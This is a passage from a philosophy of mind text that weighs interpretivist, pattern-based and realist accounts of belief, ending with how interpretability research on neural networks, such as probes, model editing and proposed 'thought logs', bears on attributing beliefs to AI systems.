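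The most damaging objection is that a person can have a belief that never shows in his behaviour. Suppose a man out walking glimpses a rabbit in some tall grass, thinks "a rabbit", and forgets about it before he gets home. He gives no sign of having seen it. An interpreter who knew only what he actually did would not attribute the belief to him, or would be undecided. Yet he did believe for a moment that there was a rabbit ahead, and he would have mentioned it to a hunter if he had met one on the path.

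So the interpreter needs to know what the man would have done in other circumstances. Byrne replies that no real interpreter, whether a neighbour or an anthropologist, has vast knowledge of this kind beyond what they could learn by watching. An interpreter who had it would be so unlike us that we could no longer defend interpretivism by appealing to how we understand each other. This objection matters less to someone who, like Lewis, only wants to know which facts make it true that the man has a belief. But Byrne does not count Lewis as an interpretivist, and an account of that kind does not need an interpreter.

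An interpretivist might concede that the interpreter misses some beliefs but still claim that she is right about those she attributes. Byrne responds with the example of a man who looks at a cup in good light, says that it is there, and reaches for it when the tea is ready. The man may believe the cup is an illusion and be pretending to be fooled. To rule this out, the interpreter again has to know what he would do in other circumstances.

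In one of Byrne's stranger cases, a believer gives off rays that confuse any interpreter nearby. In another, a man is certain, on excellent evidence, that nobody is observing him, and would lose this belief as soon as an interpreter observed him. Language is a more ordinary obstacle. The interpreter has to learn what a speaker's words mean without first knowing what he believes, and Byrne finds no good argument that she always could. Even if every language can be learned from some speaker, this particular speaker may talk too rarely for her to learn his language from him.

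Bruno Mölder, in *Belief: Minimal Non-Realism and the Constitutive Role of Interpretation*, defends a version that expects less of the interpreter. He holds that people have the mental states that are "canonically ascribable" to them, whether or not anyone actually ascribes them. An ascription is canonical if it combines the information about a person's behaviour, background, other attitudes and the stimuli affecting her into a coherent whole, and would not need revising if somebody made it.

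This is partly an answer to a dilemma that Krzysztof Posłajko posed for interpretivists. If the judgements of ordinary interpreters determine what people believe, those interpreters can never be wrong. But if what people believe depends on the judgements of an ideal interpreter, those judgements may have little to do with ours. Mölder's standard avoids both problems, because an ordinary person can meet it in principle but can also fail to.

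Posłajko objects that interpretation then seems to play no special part. A boulder is a rock more than 25.6 centimetres across, and nobody thinks boulders depend on our classifying them. Mölder answers that we can't settle what someone believes with a fixed test, in the way that we can settle whether a rock is a boulder by measuring it. The interpreter has to fit the evidence together afresh each time, using a skill that nobody can fully write down as rules.

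Mölder's answer explains why we have to interpret people to find out what they believe. It gives less support to the claim that having a belief consists in being interpretable. Doctors also need skills that they can't reduce to rules, but an illness doesn't consist in being diagnosable. For Mölder, the cases differ because having a belief is nothing more than fitting a certain description, which a realist about inner states denies. His theory also has difficulty with the rabbit, because knowing that it was in front of the man doesn't tell us whether he noticed it.

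### Beliefs as patterns

Dennett holds that describing an agent as having beliefs is justified only if it makes the agent's behaviour easier to predict. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) begins with a picture of ten rows of ninety printed dots, where each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones. He then adds random errors that change some of the dots.

Dennett's test is that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anybody ever finds that description. Take a picture made of 900 black or white dots, which takes 900 bits to send dot by dot. If a rule predicts all but 9 of the dots, we can send the rule and the positions of those 9 dots, which takes about 90 bits plus a few for the rule. If the rule gets a quarter of the dots wrong, even the best code needs about 730 bits on average. If it gets half of them wrong, no code saves any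 bits, and the pattern is gone.

Dennett counts beliefs as real patterns because attributing them lets us predict behaviour with far less calculation. If we throw a brick at someone who sees it coming, we can predict that she will duck, which we could never do by tracing the light to her eyes and the signals along her nerves. Dennett also imagines a chess computer built inside the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule. We could predict its next move by calculating the state of a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps. If we realise that it is playing chess, we can just look for the best move, although we will be wrong whenever it plays badly. Dennett thinks we save at least as much calculation when we attribute beliefs to each other. Astrologers also see patterns, but he notes that people have got rich only by selling those patterns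 to others, not by betting on them.

By this standard the Body has beliefs, because attributing them helps us predict its behaviour as well as it helps us predict our own. That is defensible, especially if the computer is inside the skull. The standard also seems to imply that the woman who only pretends to doubt that it will rain really does doubt it, which is harder to accept.

Jerry Fodor was a much stronger realist. As Dennett describes Fodor's view, the pattern we see in behaviour is real only if it reflects a clearer pattern of sentences in the brain, which slips and other disturbances blur. Lewis also took beliefs to be inner states, but he thought a state counts as a belief partly because of what it usually does in others of the agent's kind.

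Dennett replies that behaviour can be orderly without anything inside the agent representing that order. The shape of a bird's wing conforms to the principles of aerodynamics, but nothing in the bird has to represent them. He also made pictures that look much like the striped ones by starting from blurry bands, rather than from clean stripes, and repeatedly sharpening the contrast. He argues that it can be reasonable to describe both sets of pictures as stripes and ignore how they were made. A realist can agree that this is reasonable if the aim is only to predict the next dot, and still say that there is a fact about which process produced a picture. Dennett himself says that close inspection can reveal which one did.

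### When two interpretations tie

Dennett's view has its most surprising consequence when two interpretations do equally well. He imagines Brown and Jones, who have different interpretations of a woman called Ella and bet on what she will do. We can put them outside the house of the woman with the umbrella for 100 mornings. Brown thinks she believes the forecast but is forgetful. Jones thinks she ignores the forecast and goes by the sky, though she sometimes misjudges it. Suppose their predictions turn out like this:

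| | Jones is right | Jones is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Brown is right | 84 mornings | 6 mornings |
| Brown is wrong | 6 mornings | 4 mornings |

Brown and Jones are each right on 90 mornings. Suppose also that neither can find anything in his failures that would help him improve. They still disagree about which of her acts are mistakes. If rain is forecast but the sky is clear and she leaves her umbrella behind, Brown thinks she has made a mistake, while Jones thinks her decision is sensible. Philosophers disagree about what such a tie would mean if it lasted.

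| View | What it implies about the woman |
|---|---|
| Davidson | Brown and Jones may be describing the same attitudes in different terms, as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperature |
| Dennett | Both patterns are real, and which one to use depends on the observer's purposes |
| Interpretivism, in Byrne's version | It is indeterminate whether she believes the forecast |
| Mölder | Both interpretations may be within the range of acceptable ones |
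| Realism about inner states | At most one of them is right, depending on what is inside her |

Dennett rejects the comparison with temperature because Brown and Jones make different predictions, which two accurate thermometers would never do. Brown and Jones might even disagree about whether someone's life is in danger. But Dennett argues only that such a tie could last, and doesn't claim to have found one. Brown could probably break the tie in this example by asking the woman every morning what she thinks of the forecast.

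Dennett concedes that a close enough look at what happened just before an act would favour one interpreter over the other. He doesn't think this refutes the other interpreter, because someone who looks that closely has stopped predicting from beliefs and desires and is studying how the agent works. A realist would treat evidence about how the agent works as the best evidence of what the agent believed.

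### What looking inside would add

Researchers can know nearly everything about what an artificial neural network computes, which isn't yet possible for a person's brain. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, compares these researchers to the observer in Lewis's story who knew every physical fact about Karl. He proposes that they use a system's mechanisms, as well as its behaviour, to find out its beliefs, goals and credences. The eventual aim would be a "thought log", a running list of these attitudes. A log for a chess program might record the goal of winning, a credence of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. Chalmers also allows for looser versions of these attitudes, which even a thermostat could have, so the project can proceed before we know whether AI systems have minds.

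To write such a log, we need to know what makes an inner state represent rain. Chalmers finds two ideas in most theories. One is that a state represents what it carries information about, which is roughly what it correlates with under the relevant conditions. The other is that a state represents something if it guides further thought and behaviour directed at that thing.

Information alone is not enough for belief. Suppose the woman's knee always aches a few hours before it rains, and she has never noticed the connection. The ache carries reliable information about rain, but it doesn't lead her to take an umbrella, bring in the washing or feel surprised if the day stays dry. So the ache doesn't make her believe that rain is coming. It could if she began to rely on it when planning her day.

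To tell belief from other attitudes, we also need to know how the agent uses the state. An agent can believe that it will rain, hope that it will, or suppose that it will for the sake of argument. All three involve representing rain, but they affect the agent's plans differently. Chalmers stresses that it matters a great deal whether an AI system believes a war has broken out or has a war as its goal.

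A belief can be linked to use in this way even if the agent never acts on it. The monk can draw conclusions from his confidence that it will rain, and that confidence would affect his choices if he came to care about getting wet. The deceiver's expectation of rain adds to her private dread and would guide her actions again if she stopped pretending. Block's machine has no single state that could do any of this.

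In a study Chalmers describes, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a neural network to play the board game Othello. They then trained a second program, called a probe, to tell from the network's activity which squares held black or white pieces. The probe succeeded, which showed that the activity carried this information. But such correlations are easy to find, and the network might not have been using the information. To test this, researchers altered the activity to what it would have been if a black piece had been white. The network then made moves that suited a white piece.

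Other attempts show that such states may guide only some of the relevant behaviour. Kevin Meng and colleagues altered a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The altered model advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, but it did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". Similarly, Jack could give his neighbour's apartment from her name, but not her name from her apartment. So even when we look inside an agent, we still have to decide how much a state has to do before it counts as a belief.

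A typical probe tests a single proposition, and researchers can train it only if they already know when that proposition is true, which is easy to establish for an Othello board but hard in almost every other setting. It is also unclear how to extend probing from beliefs to goals. Chalmers wrote in 2025 that researchers did not yet have broad and reliable techniques for logging a system's attitudes.

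Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that findings about mechanisms need grounding in behaviour across many contexts. They discuss probes that seem to detect which sentences a language model represents as true. An early probe failed on sentences containing a negation, although later work overcame many such problems. Even a probe that sorts sentences correctly might be detecting what experts widely believe rather than what is true, since the two mostly coincide.

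Friedman and Duede also suggest that the model may accept things without believing them. A lawyer may accept that her client is innocent while she prepares his defence, whatever she thinks. Acceptance guides what she does and has to be fairly consistent, so a state could pass many of the usual tests for belief and still be acceptance. Friedman and Duede would tell the two apart by changing the evidence and the stakes. Belief should respond to the evidence and stay the same across contexts, while acceptance should vary with the stakes. But this test assumes a particular theory of belief. On Weatherson's theory, Hiram stops believing what he did about the bank because of what is at stake, and the test would wrongly classify that belief as acceptance.

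Friedman and Duede compare the situation to research on weakly electric fish, which find objects in the dark by sensing distortions in an electric field. Researchers had studied the fish's responses by applying signals to the whole body. They did not realise that prey produce much narrower signals until they watched the fish catching prey. When they applied narrower signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism that they would otherwise have missed. The example shows that researchers can use behaviour to decide which internal mechanisms to look for, but still have to investigate those mechanisms directly.

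The objection is therefore strongest against studying a mechanism in only one kind of task. Researchers could get both sorts of evidence by changing the stakes while reading a probe. They could never detect the woman's perfect imitation of the doubter from behaviour alone. Friedman and Duede accept that work on mechanisms is worthwhile, but they think we can answer many practical questions about AI systems without deciding whether the systems have beliefs. In one study they cite, language models gave their views on questions such as whether to ban single-use plastics, then made a related choice, such as between disposable and reusable utensils. Both their stated views and their choices shifted after the models had debated or read about the subject. Anyone using the models would want to know about these shifts, even if the models have no beliefs.

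Marcus Ashby doubts that a thought log would have a unique set of attitudes to record. In *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a poster on the programme of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology conference (ESPP, 2026), he argues that if interpretivism is true, several incompatible sets of attitudes may make equally good sense of a system's behaviour and internal organisation. The log's contents would then depend on choices its designers had already made. He concludes that we must either give up interpretivism or justify stricter constraints on interpretation.

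The awning controller illustrates the problem. We know everything about how its dial works, yet we can read the dial at 2 as a credence of either 0.8 or 0.9 that the season is rainy, provided we adjust the desires we attribute to it to match. The idea that states represent what they carry information about might help us choose between these readings. If "wet" reports are twice as likely in a rainy season where the controller operates, that favours 0.8, and if they are three times as likely, that favours 0.9. But this works only if the controller is right about how reliable its sensor is, and an agent can have false beliefs about that.
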